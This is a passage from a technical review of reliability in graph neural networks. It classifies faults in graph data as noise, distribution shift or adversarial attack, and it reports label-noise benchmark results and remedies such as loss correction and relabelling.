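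The survey states the criterion in two ways. The introduction places noise and shift in the data generation process, while the closing discussion places them in the generation of the *training* data and drops the word "typically". The narrower wording does not suit distribution shift. The survey's own examples include social and financial networks whose structure changes over time, and a payment network can change after the training data are complete. The broader wording does not suit attacks on a live payment network. If data generation includes everything the model reads in use, it never ends on such a network, so no attack can come after it.

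### Separating timing from intent

The criterion combines two questions: when the fault entered the data, and whether someone meant to mislead the model. Either answer can occur with the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Nobody meant to mislead the model | Someone meant to mislead the model |
|---|---|---|
| During data generation | An annotator misreads an account, or the team samples too few new customers | A fraudster opens fake accounts, or bribes an annotator |
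| After data generation | A program drops part of each record, or customers change their habits | An intruder changes edges in the stored graph |

The survey's wording fits the top left cell (noise or shift) and the bottom right cell (attack), but the other two cells also cover realistic cases. In an injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes to a graph instead of altering existing ones. The survey describes this as more practical than changing the original graph, which requires a high level of access. On a payment platform, an attacker can add nodes by opening accounts through the same form every other customer uses. Those accounts enter the graph as ordinary new data, so the attack happens during data generation.

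Intent is the better question for deciding whether something is an attack. The survey's definition of an attack includes an aim, to make the model misbehave, but no date. Timing is still worth recording because it indicates where to make the repair: in the annotation, the software that prepares the data, the stored graph or the live system. This gives a short procedure:

1. Name the model and what it predicts.
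2. Ask whether someone made the change so that this model would give a wrong answer. If so, the fault is an attack, whenever it happened.
3. If not, ask whether the dataset misstates or omits something that was true of the graph. If so, the fault is noise.
4. Whatever the answers so far, compare the training data with the data in use. If their distributions differ, there is also a distribution shift.
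5. Record when the fault entered and what evidence supports the answer about intent. If there is no evidence, write "unknown", not "noise".

A fault can end up in two categories, or in none.

### False profiles and disguised links

Some social network users give false details about themselves, such as their age, to protect their privacy. The survey counts their profiles as attribute noise, even though the falsehoods are deliberate and the criterion describes noise as free of deliberate design. The classification fits the criterion only if "deliberate design" means an intent to mislead the model.

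If the holder of account a in the eight-node example enters a false age that changes the account's feature from 1.0 to −1.0, the model misclassifies v, just as it did after the data entry error. The false age is noise for a model that predicts fraud, because the holder only wanted to hide their age and may never have heard of v.

Suppose the platform also uses the same data to train a second model, which predicts users' ages for advertisers. The user wants that model to get the answer wrong, so for the second model the same entry is an attack. This is why the procedure begins by naming the model. Calling the entry an attack does not imply blame, and the attacker may have every right to keep the information private. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (Ju, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes NetFense, a method that changes a graph's edges to fool people who try to extract private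 information. The survey lists NetFense as privacy protection, although it is an attack on the model it fools.

Engineers also add errors for privacy. KProp, another method in the same survey, adds random noise to node features before message passing and relies on aggregation to average most of it out. If each feature receives an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the average of the four values at v has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a node with 99 neighbours, it is 0.1. This error counts as noise, even though engineers add it deliberately after data collection, because nobody intends it to cause wrong predictions. It is easier to test against than most noise because the engineers know its distribution.

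A fault caused by a malicious person is an attack on the model only if that person chose the input for its effect on the model. Ju and colleagues mention GNNs that detect cyber threats and then encounter a type of intrusion absent from their training data. They treat this as a problem of unfamiliar data, which is right if the intruder invented a new way to break into a network to harm its owner, without choosing the technique for its effect on the detector. If the intruder tried several techniques until the detector stopped raising alarms, the fault would be both an attack and a shift.

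Disguised links are harder to classify by the survey's criterion. A fraudster may pay honest customers so that a fraudulent account looks ordinary, and may do this before the bank collects any data. The survey cites a paper by Dou and colleagues (2020) on "camouflaged fraudsters", but only as an example of GNNs' progress in finance.

Suppose the fraudulent account, e, has no links at first. Its score is its own feature, −1.0, and the model correctly puts it in class 0. The fraudster then makes real payments to f and g, which raises the score of e to (−1.0 + 0.9 + 1.2)/3 = 0.37, and the model puts it in class 1.

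The payments took place, so the database is accurate and there is no noise. By the survey's timing criterion, this is not an attack either, because everything happened during data generation. Under the procedure, it is an attack because the fraudster made the payments to get a wrong answer. If the fraudsters in the training data used different disguises or none, the relation between an ego-graph and its label has also changed, so this is also a distribution shift.

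Calling it an attack has practical consequences. The bank can restore a backup of the graph after an intrusion, but no backup exists of a graph without the disguise, and deleting the payments would make the record false. Each link also requires a real payment to a real account, so a limit in money describes the attacker's budget better than a limit on the number of edges.

### Labels that an attacker has flipped

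Kim and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the causes of wrong labels in real graph data, alongside unreliable data collection and human error. Ju and colleagues describe label-flipping attacks as similar to noisy labels, except that an attacker chooses the wrong labels, and they discuss a defence against them in their section on label noise. If attacks can cause label noise, it seems odd to treat noise and attack as separate categories.

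*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) removes the difficulty by distinguishing between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, an error is a part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service.

In the eight-node graph, the fault is a clerk's mistake or an intruder's edit, the error is the false edge, and the failure is a wrong class for v. A false edge to d causes a failure, but a false edge to e is an error that causes none, because v stays in class 1.

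In these terms, "label noise" in the list by Kim and colleagues means errors, and an attack is one of the faults that can produce them. The survey's three categories mix these levels. "Noise" describes what is wrong with the data, "attack" describes how it came to be wrong, and "distribution shift" describes a difference between two sets of data. A useful report on flipped labels therefore lists the error and the fault separately. The error might be "40 of 1,000 training labels are wrong", and the fault might be "an annotator took bribes", "annotators confused two classes" or "unknown".

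The procedure sorts by fault, so it classifies labels that someone flipped to mislead the model as an adversarial attack. This holds whether an annotator gave wrong answers during data generation or an intruder edited the finished file.

### Lost information, rare classes and biased records

When a program turns a node's raw description into numbers, it can lose information, and the survey counts this loss as attribute noise. Suppose the program records only which words a payment description contains. "Bank pays customer" and "customer pays bank" then produce identical rows, and the model cannot tell a refund from a purchase. The loss happens after collection, and nobody meant to mislead the model. It is also noise under the procedure, because the dataset omits something true.

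The survey describes noise as irreducible even with infinitely many samples, which fits this fault poorly. Another million payments in the same format would not separate the two descriptions, but a program that keeps the order of the words would. The noise is irreducible only for someone who cannot change the program. If the bank replaces the program after training, the new program will produce different numbers for the same accounts, and the model will face a distribution shift.

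Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others. The survey treats it as a special case of label shift, and gives the example of a test set with equal class frequencies and a training set with unequal ones. Ju and colleagues define it without mentioning a test set. Their imbalance ratio is

$$\frac{\min_i |C_i|}{\max_i |C_i|}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of examples in class i. A training set of 900 honest and 100 fraudulent accounts has a ratio of 100/900, or about 0.11. If a tenth of the accounts in use are fraudulent too, the classes are just as unbalanced there, but nothing has shifted. The labels are correct and nobody has interfered, so this imbalance belongs to none of the three categories.

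Whether class imbalance counts as a distribution shift can depend on how the tester measures success. A model that labels every account honest has an accuracy of 90% on this data. A bank that cares equally about both classes might instead average the accuracy within each class, which would give the model (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. This average equals the model's accuracy on test data in which half the accounts are fraudulent and the accounts within each class are unchanged. Using it therefore introduces a label shift between training and testing.

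The survey also places fairness problems caused by societal bias under sub-population shift. "Bias" covers several different faults, however. Suppose a bank examined accounts in one district more closely than elsewhere for many years:

- Fraud in other districts often went unnoticed, and the bank recorded those accounts as honest. Their labels are wrong, so this is noise.
- The district supplied half the training accounts but only a tenth of the bank's customers. This is a sub-population shift.
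- Every label is correct and the proportions match, but the model still wrongly blocks more honest customers in the district than elsewhere. This is none of the three threats. The bank has to decide which errors it will accept and change what it trains the model to achieve.

A team that treated all of these as sub-population shift might rebalance the districts and leave the wrong labels in place.

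### Why data alone cannot settle intent

Wrong labels, like false edges, can be accidental or malicious. In one of the datasets that Kim and colleagues built, a language model used in place of a human annotator put the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* in the category "Middle East" instead of "World". The mistake is understandable, but someone who wanted a book recommendation system to stop showing Islam among world religions could have entered the same label.

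Patterns can still make one cause of a fault more probable than another. A random change to a single edge at v has a 1 in 7 chance of producing the damaging link to d, while an attacker who knows the model always chooses that link. Finding the link therefore multiplies the odds of an attack over an accident by seven.

Suppose past investigations suggest that only 1 such change in 100 is an attack. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99 and rise to 7 to 99, a probability of about 7%, so an accident is still much more likely. If investigators found the most damaging of seven changes at each of three separate nodes, and knew that all three had the same kind of cause, the odds would become 7³ to 99, or 343 to 99, and the probability of an attack would be about 78%.

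This calculation depends on assumptions that can easily be wrong. Accidents, like attacks, may concentrate on vulnerable nodes, since an annotator is more likely to misjudge an honest account that deals mostly with fraudsters. The attacker also may not choose the most damaging change every time. An attacker who picked changes in the same proportions as accidents would leave no statistical trace, but in this example the attack would then succeed only 1 time in 7. An attacker who has to blend in more does less damage per change on average.

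The definition of a fault as an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause suits this problem. Avižienis and colleagues note that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a harmful mistake was an accident or the result of professional incompetence. Deciding whether someone meant to mislead a model is probably no easier. The answer in step 2 of the procedure is a judgement that new evidence can overturn, so the evidence for it belongs in the record too.

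### What the category tells a tester

Classifying faults by intent can be useful even when nobody can observe the intent, because a tester does not always need to know who caused a past fault. The tester has to decide what to prepare the model for, and the category determines whether to measure the average result (for noise) or search for the worst one (for an attack).

If a fault's history is unknown and it could be deliberate or accidental, testing for an attack is the cautious choice. A model's worst result over a set of permitted changes cannot be better than its average over the same set. A model that withstands every change in the set will also withstand an accident that causes one of them at random.

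The sets of changes are seldom the same size, however. A tester might prove that no five edge changes can alter a prediction. In the citation graph Cora-ML, a 1% error rate would make about 82 edges wrong. The proof covers any five of these errors but not all 82 together. A team that does not know the cause of its bad data may need to test against both a few well-chosen changes and many accidental ones.

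The category also leaves out details that matter for testing. Average-case tests suit false profiles, but users who lie may all lie in the same direction. Errors that all lower the features would not cancel across v and its neighbours, as random errors partly would. Worst-case tests suit disguised links, but the search should cover only the edge changes a fraudster could realistically make, because an unlimited search would test the bank against attacks it does not face.

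To test for distribution shift, the tester needs examples from the conditions the model will face, such as next year's payments or another bank's customers. If the tester cannot collect them, he or she has to say which changes seem plausible. Neither averaging over random errors nor searching for the worst edit is a natural starting point for shift.

### Sorting by what is wrong with the data

Ju and colleagues divide the difficulties of real graph data into imbalance, noise, privacy and out-of-distribution data, which differ significantly from the training data. They say the survey by Li, Wu and colleagues is the closest to theirs, and they present imbalance and privacy as additions to its three threats.

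The separate class for imbalance covers the bank whose training data and customers both include 10% fraudsters. It also draws attention to an imbalance that class counts miss. A training set might contain 50 honest and 50 fraudulent accounts, a ratio of 1, but all the fraudulent accounts might be in one part of the network. Ju and colleagues discuss methods that account for where the labelled nodes are, and note that researchers have studied this kind of imbalance less. In the three-way division it would be a distribution shift, because the fraudulent accounts in training have different surroundings from those elsewhere.

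Privacy covers attacks that extract information, whether or not they cause the model to make errors. In a membership inference attack, for example, an attacker uses the model's answers to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. The attacker may change nothing in the graph, and every prediction may be correct. None of the survey's three formulas describes this, because the survey is about reliability, which Wu and colleagues treat separately from privacy.

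The survey by Ju and colleagues has no separate class for adversarial attacks on the data. It places GNNGuard, a defence that removes suspicious edges, under structure noise, along with DropEdge, which removes random edges during training to vary the data. This grouping helps readers with a graph full of false edges find methods for repairing it without first finding out who added them. However, a method's category does not indicate whether it can withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

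Their two main types of noise are label noise and structure noise. False profiles and badly encoded descriptions fit neither type, because the features can be wrong even when the labels and edges are correct. The three-way division handles these cases better because its noise formula has a separate term for features.

### Sorting by the history of a fault

Avižienis and colleagues wrote about computer systems in general, long before GNNs were common. They classify faults from eight viewpoints with two options each, including whether a fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, and from natural causes or human actions. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, but many make no sense because, for example, a natural fault such as a lightning strike has no motive. The paper identifies 31 likely combinations.

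Two of the viewpoints are especially useful here, the *objective* (whether a person wanted to cause harm) and the *intent* (whether the person acted deliberately). A clerk who types the wrong account number makes a mistake, which is neither malicious nor deliberate. An engineer who chooses a crude encoding to save memory makes a decision that is deliberate but not malicious. An intruder who plants a false edge is malicious, and the paper does not classify malicious faults by intent.

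The survey describes noise and shift as lacking deliberate human design, and attacks as the deliberate work of malicious people. This criterion leaves out deliberate acts without malice, such as an engineer's. Two of the survey's examples of attribute noise, false profiles and lost information, can come from such acts, which is why they fit the criterion so badly.

Avižienis and colleagues attribute deliberate faults without malice to trade-offs during development, such as accepting a weakness for speed, convenience or cost. They add that people often recognise these faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. Checking every entry twice would catch a clerical slip such as the wrong account number, but not the crude encoding, because each entry would match what the program was supposed to produce. This suggests that someone has to review the decision to use that encoding.

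The paper also classifies the phase in which a fault arises separately from whether the fault is malicious. A malicious fault may enter during development, like a Trojan horse hidden in software, or during use, like an intrusion. The paper's scheme therefore covers all four cells of the table above, including the two that the survey's wording leaves out.

The three-way division also lacks the idea of *vulnerability*, an internal fault that allows an external one to do harm. A false edge comes from outside the model, but it can flip the prediction for v only because the model gives every neighbour equal weight and v has few neighbours. This weakness is the same whether the edge is noise or an attack, so classifying the edge does not identify it. The team could correct the edge and still have a model that the next false edge would mislead.

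Distribution shift is hard to place among the 31 classes because it can occur without anything in the system breaking. The nearest match is a faulty specification. Avižienis and colleagues observe that the description of a system's operating environment may omit something. If a bank approves a model for last year's customers and then uses it on new kinds of accounts, the omission is in the bank's plan for the model. This view is helpful because it directs attention to the person who decided where the model was fit for use. For measuring a shift, the survey's comparison of distributions is a better starting point.

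### Sorting attacks by what the attacker wants and can do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The taxonomy is therefore useful only after someone has concluded that a fault was deliberate, or has decided to prepare for an attacker.

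Attacks on models that make predictions can be sorted by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In the three-way division, they all fall under adversarial attack, which is described by a single formula in which the attacker raises the model's loss by changing the graph.

That formula does not cover every goal an attacker may have. An attacker may want to make a system give wrong answers (violating integrity), extract information from it (violating privacy), or prevent other people from using it (violating availability). One attack on availability sends inputs that make a model consume more energy or take longer to respond. The model's answers may all still be right, in which case the loss does not rise.

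The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the test data, the model, its source code and the labels, and the ability to query the model. An annotator who takes bribes can change labels. Someone who opens fake accounts can add training examples but may have to leave the labelling to the bank, which makes any poisoning "clean-label". The three-way division would class both as attackers, but a bank would need different safeguards against them. Having a second annotator check the labels could help against the bribed annotator, but not against clean-label poisoning, which works with correct labels.

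The attacker's knowledge determines how demanding a worst-case test should be. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box tests as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. The fraudster who disguises account e probably falls between the two. They cannot read the model's weights but may notice which payments the bank blocks, and each blocked payment works like the answer to a query.

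The taxonomy also distinguishes attacks during training from attacks after deployment. This is a better boundary than the end of data generation because new data arrive on a live network in both stages, and data collection may never finish. The timing of an attack also affects the repair. If the fraudster's disguised accounts were in the training data, the bank may have to correct their labels and retrain the model. If they appeared only after deployment, the model's weights are unaffected, and retraining on the old data would reproduce the same weakness.

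## Measuring the effect of inherent noise

Because inherent noise is accidental, testers need to know the average damage from the errors that are likely to occur. Real graphs seldom come with a list of their errors, so testers usually take a graph that researchers treat as correct, add errors at a known rate, and train a model on the result. They then compare its accuracy with that of a model trained on the original graph. They repeat this with several random draws of errors, because a single draw may miss the nodes that matter most. The comparison measures only the effect of the added noise, since any false edges already in the original graph are in the training data of both models.

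### False and missing edges

*Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* gives protein interaction networks as an example of structure noise. An edge in these networks means that an experiment found two proteins binding, but the experiment can detect binding that never happens in a living cell or miss binding that does.

Testers add false edges and remove true ones at separate rates, and the two changes do different damage. Suppose a graph has two equally common classes, and a node has ten neighbours, eight of them from its own class. Adding ten random false edges gives the node about five more neighbours from each class. The share of neighbours from its own class falls from 80% to about 65%, and the lead over the other class halves from 60 percentage points to about 30.

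Random deletions leave the expected share of neighbours in the node's class at 80%, but they make the average over the remaining neighbours less reliable. If each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of sharing the node's class, the majority is wrong 2% of the time with nine neighbours and 10% of the time with three.

Random errors may still do less damage than real ones. A protein that sticks to almost anything in a test tube would gain many false edges, whereas adding edges independently would spread the same number across the graph.

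The main remedies weight or prune edges. An attention mechanism, for instance, learns a weight for each edge, so that a suspicious neighbour counts for less in the average. Suppose the eight-node graph contains the false link between v and e, and the model gives a weight of 0.1 to any neighbour whose feature has the opposite sign to v's. The score of v is then (2.0 − 0.06 − 0.10)/3.2 = 0.58, compared with 0.08 without the weights. This is higher than the correct score of 0.35 because the weights suppress the genuine neighbour c as well as e.

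Like pruning, weighting relies on homophily. It also assumes that the features are correct and, if the weights come from training, that most labels are too. *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* notes that removing one type of noise often requires clean information of another type.

### Missing and wrong features

Users leave profile fields blank, sensors break, and patients decline to answer questions. A test has to imitate the reason for a gap as well as the number of gaps. Serrano, Jeudy and colleagues (2026), in *Drop the mask! GAMM*, use the example of salaries missing from a company's records:

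- A random database glitch deleted them. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random".
- Junior employees report their salaries less often, and the records show who is junior. This is "missing at random", a confusing name which means that the gaps depend only on recorded data.
- The best-paid employees hide their salaries. This is "missing not at random", because the gaps depend on the hidden values themselves.

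In a graph, gaps can also depend on a node's position or on its neighbours. Someone with few contacts may fill in less of a profile, and someone may hide a salary because of what friends earn. To delete features according to a node's number of links, Serrano and colleagues use

$$P(\text{missing}) = \sigma(\omega \cdot \deg(v) + b)$$

Here deg(v) is the number of links at v, and σ converts any number into a probability. The constant ω sets how strongly the number of links affects that probability, and b is chosen so that 20%, 50% or 80% of all values are missing. They tested methods for filling in missing values on twelve graphs. Methods that worked well on the traditional kinds of gap performed poorly when the gaps depended on the graph.

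The eight-node example shows how filling in missing values can fail because of why they are missing. Suppose the three accounts with negative features, c, d and e, all leave the field blank, and the bank fills each gap with the average of the other five values, which is 0.82. Every feature is then positive, so every average the model computes is positive, and it puts all eight accounts in class 1.

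Other feature reconstruction methods spread known values along the edges, assuming that neighbours have similar features. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a model can ignore why values are missing. Whether a value is missing may depend on recorded features but not on missing ones, and once the features are known, it must not depend on the label.

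Their alternative, which needs neither condition, puts a zero in each gap, adds a column marking which values are missing, and trains an ordinary GNN on the result. In the example, the model could learn that a blank suggests class 0. This simple method was competitive with specialised ones, but the meaning of a blank can change. If the bank later made the field compulsory, the marker would no longer help. Ferrini and colleagues therefore also test models on data whose gaps have a different cause or frequency from those in training.

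A tester usually cannot tell from the data which kind of gap is present. If salary and experience rise together, gaps that depend on salary look much like gaps that depend on experience. Serrano and colleagues call the two explanations statistically indistinguishable without further assumptions. Testing several mechanisms is safer than picking one.

The choice of dataset can also hide the damage. In the citation graph Cora, each paper has 1,433 features that record whether particular words occur in it, and 98.7% of the entries are zero, so a typical paper contains about 18 of the words. If a tester replaces half of the entries with zeros, the paper keeps about nine of its words, and its neighbours supply others. Ferrini and colleagues found that accuracy on such graphs stayed high until more than 90% of the entries were gone. Models that seemed robust on these graphs failed on datasets with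 five to fifteen mostly non-zero features, such as physical measurements.

Features that are present but wrong have received less attention. *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* describes a method for filling gaps but knows of none designed specifically to correct false values. A tester who simulates false values has to decide whether neighbours' errors are related. If each of n values has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

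$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging 100 equally noisy values with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.10 times that of a single value. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, perhaps because one branch of the bank entered most of the records, the standard deviation falls only to 0.46 times that of a single value. Message passing averages out independent errors but leaves most of a shared error, so a test that uses only independent errors overstates how well a GNN handles noise.

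### Ways to corrupt labels

Wrong labels come from tired or poorly trained annotators, ambiguous cases and faulty measurements. A molecule's label may come from a laboratory experiment or from someone's reading of the literature, and either can be wrong.

Most tests use one of two simple patterns. Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, gives every wrong class the same probability. Pairwise noise sends all the wrong labels from one class to a single other class. With three classes and a noise rate of 30%, the transition matrices are

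$$T_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.7 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{pairwise}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

To add pairwise noise, testers change labels from each class to the next one in the numbering. These two classes may not be similar at all, although the usual argument for pairwise noise is that annotators confuse similar classes.

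Instance-dependent noise, unlike uniform or pairwise noise, allows some nodes to be easier to mislabel than others of their class. Kim and colleagues built the BeGIN benchmark to test it. The benchmark has ten graphs, ranging in size from 187 web pages to 76,875 children's books, and six types of noise: uniform, pairwise and four instance-dependent types. Three of these four use an algorithm to calculate how likely each node is to receive each label.

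**Topology.** A random walker starts at a node and, before each step, either stops, with a probability of 0.9, or moves to a random neighbour. The probability of a class is the chance that the walker stops at a node of that class. The starting node therefore gets at least 90% of the weight, and its direct neighbours get most of the rest. An honest account whose neighbours are all fraudulent has about a 9% probability of being labelled "fraudulent". If only a third of its neighbours are fraudulent, the probability is about 3%.

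**Features.** The algorithm averages the features in each class and measures how similar a node is to each average. If an account has a similarity of 0.6 to the average honest account and 0.3 to the average fraudulent one, its probability of the wrong label is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The formula works when similarities cannot be negative, as with word counts, but features with negative values could produce a probability below zero.

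**Model confidence.** The algorithm uses the probability that a GNN trained on correct labels predicts for each class. Each node's probabilities come from models that did not train on that node.

Since the tester sets the noise rate separately, only the ratios between these numbers matter. With topology noise, the account whose neighbours are all fraudulent is roughly three times as likely to be mislabelled as the account with a third of its neighbours fraudulent.

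For the last type, Kim and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to classify each node from its text, once with an explanation and once without. They kept a wrong label only if both answers disagreed with the dataset. On nine of the ten graphs, the model disagreed with the dataset more often when it had to explain its answer. The resulting noise rate was 30.6% on the citation graph Cora-ML and 57.5% on the graph of children's books. They then used each graph's rate for every other type of noise on that graph.

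BeGIN does not compare the language model's mistakes with human labels for the same nodes. It also treats the dataset's labels as correct, so if one of them is wrong and the language model gives the right label, the benchmark counts the right label as noise.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), a paper from outside graph learning, distinguishes these patterns by measuring how much the probabilities of wrong labels vary between items of the same class. A value of zero means that the class alone determines these probabilities, as in uniform and pairwise noise.

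### Different damage at the same noise rate

Kim and colleagues trained several models on the corrupted graphs. GraphSAGE, a GNN that uses separate weights for a node and its neighbours, had the best accuracy overall. Its results on a citation graph, a graph of history books and a graph of university web pages, with noise rates of 30.6%, 32.2% and 31.4%, were:

| Type of label noise | Cora-ML | History | Washington |
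|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 83.2% | 72.9% |
| Topology | 80.2% | 81.7% | 60.0% |
| Features | 77.2% | 82.4% | 73.1% |
| Model confidence | 76.7% | 81.5% | 65.1% |
| Uniform | 73.6% | 82.4% | 67.3% |
| Language model | 70.3% | 66.5% | 52.0% |
| Pairwise | 66.5% | 78.8% | 60.7% |

On Cora-ML, the same share of wrong labels lowered performance by 6.8 percentage points with topology noise and 20.5 with pairwise noise. A claim that a model tolerates 30% label noise is therefore useful only if the type of noise is stated. The most harmful type also differed between graphs. It was pairwise noise on Cora-ML and the language model's mistakes on the other two. Washington has only 229 nodes, and its results varied by six to eight points between runs, so small differences there mean little.

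The children's books are the most extreme case. At a noise rate of 57.5%, uniform noise lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.9%, while pairwise noise lowered it to 12.0%. Uniform noise leaves 42.5% of the books in a class with the correct label and spreads the rest evenly over the other 23 classes, 2.5% each, so the correct label is still by far the most common. Pairwise noise gives 57.5% of the books in a class the same wrong label, so a model that learns the most common label learns the wrong one.

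Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, calculate what uniform noise does to the labels around a node. If there are K classes and the noise rate is p, the expected gap between the shares of any two classes among the node's neighbours is multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{pK}{K-1}$$

A noise rate of 50% leaves 42% of the gap when there are seven classes and none of it when there are two. So even when the noise is uniform, its rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes.

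The language model's mistakes can be worse than pairwise noise because they depend on the content of the nodes. Pairwise noise mislabels books chosen at random within a class, so similar books mostly keep the correct label. A language model tends to mislabel similar books in the same way, and a GNN can then learn the mistake as if it were a rule. When Kim and colleagues generated ten sets of noisy labels, uniform noise affected different nodes each time, while the language model repeatedly mislabelled many of the same nodes.

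The harm done by each type of noise also depends on homophily. Topology noise was relatively mild on graphs where neighbours usually share a class and more harmful on graphs where they usually do not. Noise based on features had the opposite pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest that a GNN relies on edges in the first kind of graph and on features in the second, and that it is least affected by noise based on whichever it relies on.

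### How wrong labels spread

*NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens near a mislabelled node. The benchmark uses eight graphs to compare a GCN with 17 methods for handling label noise. It corrupts the training and validation labels, keeps the test labels clean, and averages the results over ten runs.

On the sparse citation graph Cora, where nodes have 3.9 neighbours on average, the GCN was tested with 30% uniform label noise. It correctly classified 80.8% of the unlabelled nodes that had a correctly labelled neighbour, 72.0% of those with no labelled neighbour, and 51.6% of those with a wrongly labelled neighbour.

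The comparison between correct and wrong labels is fairly free of confounding, because which labels are wrong is random. The figure for nodes with no labelled neighbour is harder to interpret, since those nodes tend to have fewer links and may be harder to classify anyway.

On the Amazon Photo graph, where nodes have about 31 neighbours, the three figures were 92.2%, 89.8% and 87.0%. Message passing can spread a wrong label's influence or dilute it, depending on how many other labelled nodes are nearby.

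The number of labels also matters for the graph as a whole. With 50% uniform noise on Cora, a plain GCN had an accuracy of 54.4% in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 79.3% in those by Kumar and Hemachandra. Wang and colleagues used the most common split of Cora, which has only 20 training labels per class. The gap of 25 points probably comes mainly from a larger training set in Kumar and Hemachandra's tests. If half of 20 labels are wrong, one wrong class can easily be overrepresented among them by chance, but this is much less likely with hundreds of labels.

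Wrong labels may spread further in hypergraphs, where one edge can join many nodes, such as everyone who co-wrote a paper. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Hypergraph Neural Networks under Label Noise*, adapted 13 existing remedies to hypergraphs and tested them with three types of noise at a rate of 30%. The remedies brought small gains at best and often lowered accuracy. The researchers' own method removes nodes from edges whose members have inconsistent labels, and connects unlabelled nodes to edges whose members agree.

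### Correcting the loss

If the transition matrix is known, a model can learn from noisy labels as if they were correct, at least on average. Backward loss correction does this with the inverse of the matrix. In the earlier example of annotators who mislabel 20% of each class, the matrix and its inverse are:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.333 & -0.333 \\ -0.333 & 1.333 \end{pmatrix}$$

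The corrected loss for an account is 1.333 times the ordinary loss for its recorded class, minus 0.333 times the ordinary loss for the other class.

Take a truly fraudulent account to which the model gives a 90% probability of fraud. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, which is 0.105 for "fraudulent" and 2.303 for "honest". If the annotator recorded "fraudulent", the corrected loss is 1.333 × 0.105 − 0.333 × 2.303 = −0.627. If the annotator recorded "honest", it is 1.333 × 2.303 − 0.333 × 0.105 = 3.035. The first case happens 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the average is

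$$0.8 \times (-0.627) + 0.2 \times 3.035 = 0.105$$

This equals the ordinary loss with the correct label. The errors have cancelled out without anyone identifying which labels were wrong.

The cancellation works only on average. A single corrected loss can be negative and has no lower limit, because it subtracts the loss for the other class, which grows without bound as the model becomes certain of the recorded one. A flexible model can therefore lower its corrected loss by becoming extremely confident about every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Higher noise rates make the problem worse. At 40%, the entries of the inverse are 3 and −2, and at 50% the matrix has no inverse.

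The method also assumes that someone knows the matrix or can estimate it, and that it applies to every node in a class. Wang and colleagues found that methods which estimate a matrix usually learned one with off-diagonal entries near zero, which implies almost no noise, so these methods performed much like an ordinary GCN. The researchers attribute this to the small number of labels.

In BeGIN, Kim and colleagues tested backward correction on the language model's mistakes, which no single matrix describes correctly. Backward correction reached 74.1% on Cora-ML, compared with 71.5% for a plain GCN. On a graph of Amazon products, it reached only 5.8%, while the plain GCN reached 61.3%. The Amazon graph has 44 classes, so its matrix has 1,936 entries, and a poor estimate of that many entries may explain the low result.

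### Relabelling and regularisation

Another remedy is to replace suspicious labels with those of nearby nodes. *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* describes a method that takes random walks from a node and estimates its class from the labels found along the way. This assumes that neighbours share a class and that most of their labels are correct.

A small calculation shows how strong the first assumption has to be. Suppose there are two classes, 20% of labels are wrong, and the method gives each node the majority label of five labelled neighbours. If a neighbour shares the node's class with probability h, its recorded label matches the node's true class with probability 0.8h + 0.2(1 − h). Treating the neighbours as independent gives:

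| Chance that a neighbour shares the class | Chance that its label matches | New labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 92% |
| 80% | 68% | 81% |
| 60% | 56% | 61% |

The recorded labels were already 80% correct. Relabelling every node would help a lot in the first graph, barely help in the second and do serious harm in the third.

Kumar and Hemachandra's method, LENS, is more selective. It removes a node's label from the neighbourhood of each adjacent node and checks whether the remaining labels agree more closely. If they do for more than half of the adjacent nodes, LENS flags the label as wrong. On Cora with 40% uniform noise, it caught 867 of 1,050 wrong labels but also flagged 213 of 1,658 correct ones. Most false alarms were at the borders between classes, where a correct label can differ from those around it.

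LENS can discard the flagged labels or replace them with a model's predictions. Replacing them made little difference at low noise rates. With 40% pairwise noise, it raised one variant's accuracy from 70.8% to 74.6%, although the results varied by about three to four points between runs.

On graphs where neighbours usually have different labels, agreement between a node's label and its neighbours' labels can be a sign that the label is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that mislabelled pages in the Washington graph agreed with their neighbours more often than correctly labelled pages did. A method that used agreement as evidence of a correct label would keep wrong labels and change correct ones.

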